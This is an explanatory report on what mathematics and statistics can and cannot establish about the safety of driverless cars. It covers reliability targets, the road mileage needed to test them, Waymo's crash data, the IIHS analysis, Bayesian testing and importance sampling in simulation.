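# What mathematics still cannot guarantee about fully self-driving cars

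## What a driverless car computes and what a safety guarantee would say

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software, called the automated driving system, do all the driving, with no person required to be ready to take over. Much of the system's behaviour comes from neural networks, a form of machine learning in which developers fit large mathematical functions to examples instead of writing out rules. These networks give good answers on most inputs and bad ones on a few, and nobody can list the few in advance. This makes it hard for regulators, insurers and the company's own engineers to judge whether the car is safe. A structural engineer can calculate from drawings what load a bridge will bear, but nobody has a safety proof that covers a whole car built on neural networks in ordinary traffic. Researchers can prove useful things about some of its parts, under stated assumptions.

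### Levels of automation and their limits

Most of the industry uses the vocabulary of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), by how the driving is divided between the human and the system. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while a human driver watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. When the system alerts that person, it keeps driving for at least several seconds before the handover. At Level 4 the system doesn't need that person, because it also handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue.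 At Level 5 the system can do the same in any place, weather or time of day in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

A Level 4 system, unlike a Level 5 system, is limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. A domain can also cover a whole city, and a system that drives across a hundred cities but not in snow is still Level 4.

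A higher level does not mean a safer or more sophisticated car. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything unexpected off the track. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job. The domain is therefore the place to start when proving something about a car, because it determines what the proof can assume, and a fenced track allows far stronger assumptions than a city street.

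A driverless car may also get help from people elsewhere. Under the SAE definitions, a remote assistant may look through the car's cameras, see that the object blocking the lane is an empty bag, and tell the system to proceed, but the system still does the driving. Someone who steers or brakes from afar is a remote driver, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

Driverless taxi services in the United States work inside such limits, which puts them at Level 4. The largest is Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and its markets from a couple to 15, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), which also lists Motional, Tesla and Zoox as expanding competitors. In November, Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles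 Are Piling Up* (2026) reported state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, about 357,000 a week, so a large part of the business is in that state. Waymo plans to expand to London and Tokyo, among other cities (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). Riders can travel only within each city's service area. Freeway rides have been unavailable since November 2026, when Waymo suspended them in all five markets that had them after California barred its cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

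### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

Suppose a car is doing 11 metres a second, about 25 miles an hour, on a street with a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 20 metres ahead. (The figures in this example are illustrative.)

Cameras record colour and brightness, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed. At first, these sensors pick up very little of the pedestrian, perhaps a shoe below the van's bumper and a few laser returns from an arm. The perception system then turns the sensor data into an estimate of the surroundings. If it detects the pedestrian, it adds an entry to a list of objects: pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, one metre from the car's lane, moving left at 1.5 metres a second. Any item in that entry can be wrong, and the entry can be missing if the network mistakes the arm for part of the van.

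Prediction takes the pedestrian's entry and produces possible futures, each with a weight, because the pedestrian may keep walking, stop suddenly or step back. The planner chooses the car's path and speed by comparing candidate manoeuvres against those futures. It might brake in the lane, or move over if the next lane is free. Control then converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure, and corrects many times a second for differences between the planned and actual motion.

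If the whole chain from sensor reading to braking takes 0.3 seconds, the car covers 3.3 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 8.6 metres, so the car stops after about 12 metres, with 8 to spare. If perception takes an extra 0.75 seconds to add the pedestrian to its list, the car uses up those 8 metres, even though nothing has broken down and the detection was correct.

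Luca Carlone, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also sees perception as the weak point. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, he describes the control module as well-established technology that acts on perception results nobody can guarantee are correct.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

A car that works through separate steps like these has a modular design. Engineers like this design because each module has a clear technical objective and its failures are fairly easy to interpret, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If the car hits a pedestrian, investigators can check whether the pedestrian was missing from the object list or was on the list and the planner chose badly.

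The drawbacks arise where one module passes its output to the next. Developers often tune perception to detection scores that, as Guan and colleagues note, are only weakly related to planning. Missing a person on the far pavement may lower a simple score as much as missing the one behind the van. The planner also works from a summary of the scene. The camera image may show that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, but a box with a speed attached leaves that out.

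In end-to-end driving, one learned model maps sensor data to a planned path, with few or no hand-defined steps between, and developers train it on the final driving behaviour. PilotNet, an early example, learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images into steering commands. The term has since broadened. Guan and colleagues stress that many current end-to-end systems keep internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map or a set of detected objects, and count as end-to-end because developers train these parts jointly to improve the plan. UniAD, which they treat as a turning point, organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around planning in this way.

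A car's design affects what can be proved about it. A hand-defined interface gives mathematicians a quantity to make a claim about, for instance that the position error stays below half a metre, and they can then use that claim as the starting point for a separate argument about the planner. A pure camera-to-path network has no such quantity inside it, so a claim can only be about the whole mapping from millions of pixel values to a path. Systems with learned internal structure fall in between. They may produce an object list that an engineer can inspect, but an accurate list proves little about the path unless the path depends on that list alone.

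### The car as a closed loop

Whatever its design, the car changes what it will sense next. When it brakes, its view past the van changes, and the pedestrian may see it slowing and decide to cross. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and four symbols are enough to write it down. Let sₜ be the state at time t: the position and speed of the car and of everyone near it, the grip of the road, and whatever else affects what happens next. The car never has the state itself. It has an observation oₜ, an action aₜ that it computes from its observations, and then a next state:

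oₜ = h(sₜ, vₜ)

aₜ = π(o₀, …, oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

The function h represents the sensors, and vₜ is their noise. The function π is the driving software, from perception to control. The function f describes the physics of the street. The term wₜ covers everything the car does not control, especially what other people do next, which may depend on what the car has just done.

Some states are unsafe. Call the set of them U, and let it contain, say, every state in which the car is in contact with a pedestrian. The failure probability over a stretch of driving of length T is then

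p = P(sₜ is in U for some t ≤ T),

the chance that the loop enters an unsafe state at least once. With T set to an hour, p is a failure probability per hour; analysts may also work per mile or per trip.

This number describes the whole loop and cannot be determined from a network's accuracy alone. A perception network that runs ten times a second and errs on one frame in a thousand makes 36 errors an hour. Nearly all of them may be harmless because the next frame corrects them. But at the same error rate, the car can kill someone if the errors fall on consecutive frames while that person is half hidden by a van.

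Closed loops can also amplify small mistakes. Guan and colleagues describe how this happens to models that learn by imitating human drivers. Once the model drifts from what the human would have done, it ends up in situations that were rare in its training data, where it does worse and drifts further. Many tests miss this effect because they are open-loop. They run the model on a recorded drive and measure how far its path is from the human's, so its errors never change the next image it receives. Guan and colleagues conclude that these distances alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

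### Guarantees and estimates

A mathematical guarantee is a statement proved under stated assumptions. The strictest kind, a worst-case guarantee, is that the loop never enters U from any starting state in the domain, under any disturbance the assumptions allow. For the car in the example, it could read: "At 25 miles an hour on a dry street, if nobody steps out less than 20 metres ahead and the chain from sensor to brake takes at most 0.3 seconds, the car always stops before it reaches the pedestrian."

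Such a guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead. To cover that case with the same brakes and the same delay, the car would have to pass every parked van at about 8 miles an hour. Worst-case guarantees for street driving often require either excluding the hard cases by assumption or driving very slowly.

A probabilistic guarantee allows for failure but keeps p, the probability of failure, below some small number, given assumptions about how often things happen. For example: "If people step out from behind vehicles as often, and as close to the car, as the traffic model assumes, the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below one in ten million per hour of driving." This kind of guarantee includes the hard cases and weights each by its assumed probability. It therefore depends on the accuracy of the traffic model. If real pedestrians step out twice as often as the model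 assumes, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the street.

A statistical estimate, by contrast, measures what happened in past driving, for example, "Over its last 50 million miles the car hit two pedestrians, or one per 25 million miles." This requires no model of pedestrians, because the car drove among real ones. The estimate applies to next month's driving only to the extent that conditions next month resemble those in which the car was measured.

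Researchers also combine these forms. Quanta Magazine describes work by Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, which proved that lane tracking for cars is safe if perception errors stay within a set band. The group then gives a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a given neural network's errors stay within that band. The safety claim for an actual car can therefore be no more certain than the statistics on its network, even though the reasoning about the car's motion is a proof.

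### A good record and a proof in advance

A car's safety record covers only the miles it has already driven. People often confuse that record with evidence that the car will be safe on new roads or with new software. The failure probability p depends on the software π, the mix of starting states and the behaviour wₜ of everyone else. A software update replaces π, and a new city changes the other two. In either case the old record measured a different p, and without a further argument nobody knows how far the new value is from the old.

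In September 2026, Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Miles driven in Phoenix are decent evidence about driving on dry, wide streets elsewhere, but almost no evidence about driving in snow in Denver.

Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, but a low crash rate does not prove that the next software version will do as well. The lack of a proof also does not show that the cars are dangerous, since there is no such proof for human drivers either. The evidence a regulator needs depends on the decision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles will lift its freeway restriction once it has sufficient evidence that the cars can operate safely on freeways. An average over all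 of Waymo's miles cannot provide that evidence, because the department's objection concerns construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The usual way to get evidence in advance is to test more. Mitra objects that people keep testing "until they've exhausted their resources and patience". Stopping at that point tells us little about the flaws that remain. A better stopping rule would specify how small p has to be.

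## Setting a reliability target and testing it against road miles

A reliability target usually starts from the rate at which people already die in traffic. In the United States, that rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's newest figure is 1.02, as reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) estimates 1.12. The full-year 2025 figure is a better basis for a target because the rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year than in the second. In 2025, it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters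 and 1.15 in each of the last two.

At 30 miles an hour, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death per 3 million hours, or about 345 years of driving day and night. A planner that recomputes its path ten times a second runs 36,000 cycles an hour, so this rate equals one death per 109 billion cycles. Single cycles can fail more often than that because the next one corrects most errors, but ordinary software testing is still far from the target. If a team runs a planner on a million independent scenes and finds no fault, it has shown with 95 percent confidence only that the fault rate is below about three in a million.

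### Choosing a target

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Driverless Future, a website about automated driving, argues that no society would tolerate machines that crash as often as these drivers do on average. A machine that never drinks or tires would have to make other grave errors to reach the same rate, and people would be less willing to forgive those errors.

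An attentive, sober driver would be a stricter standard. Waymo uses a model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), to judge how well its software avoids collisions. It has no crash rate for this driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock list alcohol as a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. They warn that these factors overlap and don't always cause the crash. As a rough estimate, if all of those crashes disappeared, with no overlap, and impaired or distracted people drove only a small share of the miles, the remaining rate would be about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

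A company can also promise to be several times safer than human drivers. Waymo calls its cars "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* contrasts that claim with the difficulty of proving it. The strictest candidate comes from aviation, where engineers design airliners so that a catastrophic failure of a system happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That limit applies to each way a system can fail, not to all aircraft accidents, so it does not translate directly to a car. As a limit on deaths per hour of driving, it would be about 330 times stricter than the current American rate.

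| Target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Hours per death at 30 mph | Planning cycles per death | Miles without a death needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, 2025 | 1.10 | 3 million | 109 billion | 272 million |
| Attentive, sober driver (rough) | 0.5 | 6.5 million | 235 billion | 590 million |
| Ten times better than average | 0.11 | 30 million | 1.1 trillion | 2.7 billion |
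| Aviation-style | 0.003 | 1 billion | 36 trillion | 90 billion |

The argument for the lowest of these targets is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Nidhi Kalra, interviewed for the American Statistical Association's *Exploring the Impact of Statistics in Automated Driving Systems*, says that purely rational people would put the cars on the road as soon as they saved lives on average. She adds that people do not think this way, and that acceptance depends on much more than a reliability rate. The argument also depends on being able to tell when a car has become safer than the average driver.

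### How many miles a test needs

Suppose a car's true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). A tester who wants 95 percent confidence makes n so large that a car with a rate of r would get through without a death only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.0/r

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get a required distance of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The required distance also depends on how much confidence the tester wants. At 50 percent confidence, which they say the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough.

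This is the smallest possible requirement, because it assumes that nobody dies. If k people have died, the tester needs the mileage at which a car with rate r would have had k deaths or fewer only 5 percent of the time. With m = rn for the expected number of deaths, the condition is

e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

Solving for m gives 4.74 for one death and 6.30 for two. At the 2013 rate, the required distance rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

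Showing that a car is safer than human drivers by a stated margin can take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 5 billion miles for a car whose death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better car about 43, but chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven. A test of that length therefore has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes more than 11 billion miles, about 42 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Detecting a 5 percent improvement with the same chance takes 215 billion miles.

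To measure the death rate itself to within 20 percent, a tester must observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if the car is as dangerous as the average driver.

The largest of these figures assume a car only slightly safer than human drivers, though they became famous as proof that road testing cannot establish whether self-driving cars are safe. A car with an 80 percent lower death rate would usually pass the test at 578 million miles, since it would have two deaths or fewer about 87 percent of the time. Driverless Future also objects that the RAND report should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the zero-failure requirement only slightly, to 291 million miles on 2015 data.

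### Waymo's injury record

Waymo is the only American operator with enough published mileage for such tests. By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes on surface streets with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, 82 percent fewer in which an airbag opened, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death.

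The last comparison is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports a 94.82 percent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 3 crashes where 58 were expected. According to the city figures, one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

An exact Poisson interval measures the uncertainty in a count of 3 crashes. Its upper end is 8.77, the expected number of crashes at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Its lower end is 0.62, the expected number at which 3 or more would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both by the mileage gives a 95 percent interval of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.21. If that benchmark is right, Waymo's cars had between 85 and 99 percent fewer of these crashes.

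The interval accounts only for chance, so the figure of 58 expected crashes needs a separate check. If it were twice too high, the reduction would still be about 90 percent, and at least 70 percent at the unfavourable end of the interval. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. If three of those crashes were serious, the count would double, but the reduction would still be about 90 percent. More than half of the expected crashes come from San Francisco, where the benchmark is highest, but without that city there is still only 1 crash against about 25 expected. No plausible correction would therefore eliminate the reduction in serious-injury crashes on these streets.

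### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven enough miles to make one. By January 2026 its fleet had been in two fatal crashes, according to Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco in which a Waymo was hit, and the other was in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

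Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's mileage, about 127 million miles at a point before the end of 2025, by two deaths and got a worse rate than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. Two deaths are too few to support that conclusion. The exact confidence interval for 2 deaths in 127 million miles is 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet could be several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Raifman agrees that Waymo has not driven enough for a clear answer.

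His division also compares different units. A two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death in the national rate, but as a fatal crash for each vehicle. A fleet's involvements in fatal crashes should be compared with those of human-driven vehicles. Waymo makes the same point about crashes in general, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, more than twice the figure Raifman used. At the 2025 death rate, the zero-failure test requires 272 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven almost exactly that far, but two people had died. With two deaths over that distance, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national average. Any further fatal crash raises that limit. Waymo's road miles therefore cannot yet show whether its cars kill fewer or more people than human drivers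 do. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles.

Data on less serious crashes may allow an earlier judgement. Driverless Future argues that the rates of minor, injury and fatal crashes rise and fall together, so a car that is much better at avoiding injuries is probably better at avoiding deaths. This is sensible, and Waymo adds that its cars don't speed or drive drunk, which removes leading causes of fatal crashes. But the ratio of deaths to injuries comes from human driving and may differ for driverless cars. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, which would make an equally hard crash deadlier. Machines can also fail after the impact. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival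 that has since closed, rolled 20 feet to the kerb with a pedestrian trapped beneath it; a human driver would probably have stopped. The injury record therefore makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't show how much lower.

### The insurers' study

Most of these numbers come from Waymo, so an outside count matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published one in July 2026. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes.

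The researchers then had to decide which of these crashes a person would have reported to the police, because companies report nearly everything, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. The researchers judged each case by the impact, the damage and the injuries. A crash in which an airbag opened always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and left did not. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo had 89 of those, including 64 in driverless operation.

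Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, and the same Poisson method gives a range of roughly 60 to 76 percent for that reduction, accounting only for chance. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own later figure.

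The results vary more by city. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024. Waymo's data to June 2026 cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark. The two sources count different crashes, so the later figure does not refute the earlier one, but it makes a lasting problem in Austin unlikely.

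The most debatable part of the study is its judgement about which crashes people would report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written version of the same standard to the federal reports and counted 26.8 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6 percent. If Waymo's count of driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61 percent below the human rate.

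Jang also compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data and so covers every operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, an automated car hits another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hits it. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The IIHS researchers found the same tendency in their crash rates. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

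IIHS is much less satisfied with the federal data. NHTSA collects the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and it does not require companies to disclose how far they drive. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but without mileage from the others, nobody can calculate how often their cars crash. David Harkey, the institute's president, says that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Axios reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to require companies to disclose mileage, and that Waymo supports the recommendations for fuller reporting.

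The crash reports are also easy to misread. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the entries marked "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is a poor measure of severity, because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is light.

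### Disputes over the benchmark

Liu objects that comparing Waymo's record with human driving in general is unfair, because most of Waymo's driving was on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo replies that its benchmark excludes freeways, uses crash data from the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These adjustments answer much of the objection. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark does not correct for time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Waymo's record also includes almost no driving in snow.

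A second disagreement is about unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records, and Waymo raises the human injury benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which, if anything, favours the human drivers.

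Empty cars are a more serious complication. Koopman points out that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so its crashes have fewer people to injure. Jang found that, across operators, somebody was injured in 28 percent of the automated cars' more serious crashes, against 66 percent for human drivers. The share was 44 percent when the automated car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity, although trips with passengers may also use different routes and speeds. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Its better reply is that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 percent, which empty seats cannot explain because airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. The empty seats probably still exaggerate the injury figures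 somewhat.

Waymo's benchmark also includes old cars with poor safety equipment, but the age of the cars made little difference in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

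Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that no safety claim about self-driving cars is complete without details of the remote staff who assist them. Waymo points to an audit by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. The crash rate reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff, so a regulator who uses it to predict the safety of a larger fleet also needs to know whether the number of staff will grow with the fleet.

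Liu told Zipper in January that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety. Waymo answered that it publishes its crash and location data, and the IIHS study has since addressed part of his complaint. But that study relies on companies' reports of their own crashes. Jang found that in 18 percent of the crashes where the federal form records an airbag deployment, the company's written account omits the deployment and the language model judged the crash not reportable.

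### New software, new cities and freeways

Every test so far treats the failure rate as one fixed number, but each software update can change it, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology, and that it tests each release before use. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it can hide one bad release among many good ones.

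How long a new software release needs to build up enough miles of its own depends on the kind of crash being tested. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its four older markets by the end of 2025. The total reached 262.7 million in June, an increase of about 15 million miles a month. The zero-failure test takes 14 million miles at the human benchmark for serious-injury crashes, so a release that stays on the road for a month without such a crash can pass on its own record. For deaths, the same test would take about a year and a half. Even the monthly test comes too late to decide whether to release the software, because the software has by then driven 14 million miles on public roads.

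For new cities, Jang's pricing paper borrows a method from insurance. An insurer that knows little about a city combines the city's own claims record with the average of the whole portfolio. The weight on the city's own record is

Z = w/(w + K)

where w is the amount of driving there. K is large when chance dominates each city's record and small when cities truly differ. Applied to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, the method gave weights between 0.12 and 0.46. More than half of each city's estimate thus came from other places, even after the cars had driven there for years.

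A city with no driving has a weight of zero, so its estimate depends entirely on how closely it resembles the others. Jang's model learns that resemblance from road layouts, population and past crashes. Four cities are too few to show that this works better than simpler measures, and Jang estimates that it would take about twelve. Jang reports that a common default assumption about how much cities vary produced ranges for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude, and therefore chose a narrower one. Part of the precision in the final estimates comes from that choice rather than from driving data.

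Freeways need their own test because Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets. Human drivers also set a higher standard on freeways. According to Driverless Future, interstate highways carried about a quarter of American mileage in 2015 but had about 12 percent of the fatal crashes. That is roughly 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a zero-failure test would need to cover about 600 million miles.

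### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Before engineers test a new release on the road, they have usually reviewed the design, tested the parts and watched earlier versions drive. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The assessor uses it to assign probabilities to possible failure rates before the road test, then updates them with the results.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, pointed out in 1993 that if the method starts with no earlier knowledge, a system that has run for a given time without failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without one. They concluded that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates before a system enters service.

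A Bayesian result can also depend heavily on the exact probabilities the assessor assigns to the possible death rates, and few people could defend a complete set of them. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to the road testing of driverless cars, requires only one statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the death rate is no higher than g". The method then considers every set of probabilities that agrees with this statement and uses the least favourable one.

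Let b be the rate that the car has to beat, g a lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ the assessor's confidence that they achieved it. Suppose the car drives n miles without a death. The least favourable case puts the probability θ exactly at g, the highest rate that the statement allows, and the rest just above b, where a car fails the target by as little as possible and is most likely to have got through the test. The confidence that the car beats b is then at least

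θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

and it reaches 95 percent when

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (b − g)

If b is the average driver's rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and g is a tenth of that, an assessor who was 90 percent sure beforehand needs 75 million miles without a death. The ordinary test needs 272 million, so strong earlier evidence can eliminate most of the driving. Weaker evidence doesn't reduce it, since an assessor who was 50 percent sure needs 297 million miles and one who was 10 percent sure needs 519 million.

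A death changes the least favourable case. For a car with a clean record, that case puts the rate at g. After a death, it puts the rate as low as possible, because a nearly perfect car would hardly ever have had a fatal crash. If the rate can be zero, the confidence falls to zero, so the assessor must also state a floor, a rate below which no real car could lie. For an assessor who was 90 percent sure at the start, two deaths in 271.3 million miles leave a confidence of 57 percent if the floor is a tenth of the human rate, but less than 2 percent if it is a hundredth. The difference comes entirely from the choice of floor, which no road test has checked.

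An older version's record can support a new version in a similar way. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that the old software beats the target and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the confidence that the new version beats the target is at least 85 percent. The 90 percent figure is harder to justify. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a flawed update may have caused this. An assessor needs evidence that an update is no worse before the new version has driven any road miles, so much of that evidence comes from simulation.

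## Estimating rare crashes by simulation

A simulator lets new software drive millions of miles before it reaches a public road. The simplest way to use one is plain Monte Carlo estimation: draw traffic situations at random, as often as they occur in real traffic, run the software in each, and count the crashes. If k of n independent trials end in a crash, the estimate of the failure probability p is k/n. For small p, its margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96√(p/n). Getting that margin down to 10 percent of p takes

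n = (1.96/0.1)²/p ≈ 384/p

trials, enough to produce about 384 crashes. If p is 1 in 100 million per mile, close to the American death rate, the software has to drive 38 billion simulated miles. The zero-failure test needs only about 3/p, but it shows no more than that p is below some limit.

Simulation takes a lot of computing time even for less rare events. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used plain Monte Carlo to measure how often a simple simulated car collides with another at an intersection. In the rarest of four scenarios, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 failures, or about one failure per 688,000 runs. The four scenarios together took three weeks on a computer cluster.

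Simulators that run a company's real driving software are much slower. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how a commercial self-driving truck's planner handled a single manoeuvre, another vehicle cutting in ahead. Their 2,000 plain Monte Carlo runs took 26 hours, or 47 seconds each, and none ended in a collision. If the true rate were one collision in a million cut-ins, one machine running at that speed would need about 570 years to measure it to within 10 percent.

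### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator than on the road and then correcting for the difference. Let x be everything that happens in one run, P(x) its probability in real traffic, and I(x) a marker that equals 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

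p = Σ P(x) I(x)

summed over all possible runs. The tester chooses another distribution, q, in which dangerous runs are more common, then multiplies and divides by it:

p = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

The sum has not changed, but it is now an average over runs drawn from q. The tester draws n runs from q and records 0 for each run without a crash and the likelihood ratio P(x)/q(x) for each run with one. This ratio is small if q makes the situation much more common than it is in real traffic. The estimate is the average of these n numbers. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as q gives some chance to every run that could end in a crash in real traffic.

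The parked van from the start of the report can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 10,000 passes, and the car hits 2 percent of those who do. The true failure probability is then 2 in a million per pass, and plain Monte Carlo needs 192 million passes to estimate it to within 10 percent.

Suppose the pedestrian now steps out in half of the simulated passes. Each crash then has a likelihood ratio of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 38,000 passes, 19,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 380 of them. The estimate is 380 × 0.0002/38,000, or 2 in a million, with a margin of error of 10 percent. Importance sampling reaches this margin with about one five-thousandth as many runs as ordinary simulation.

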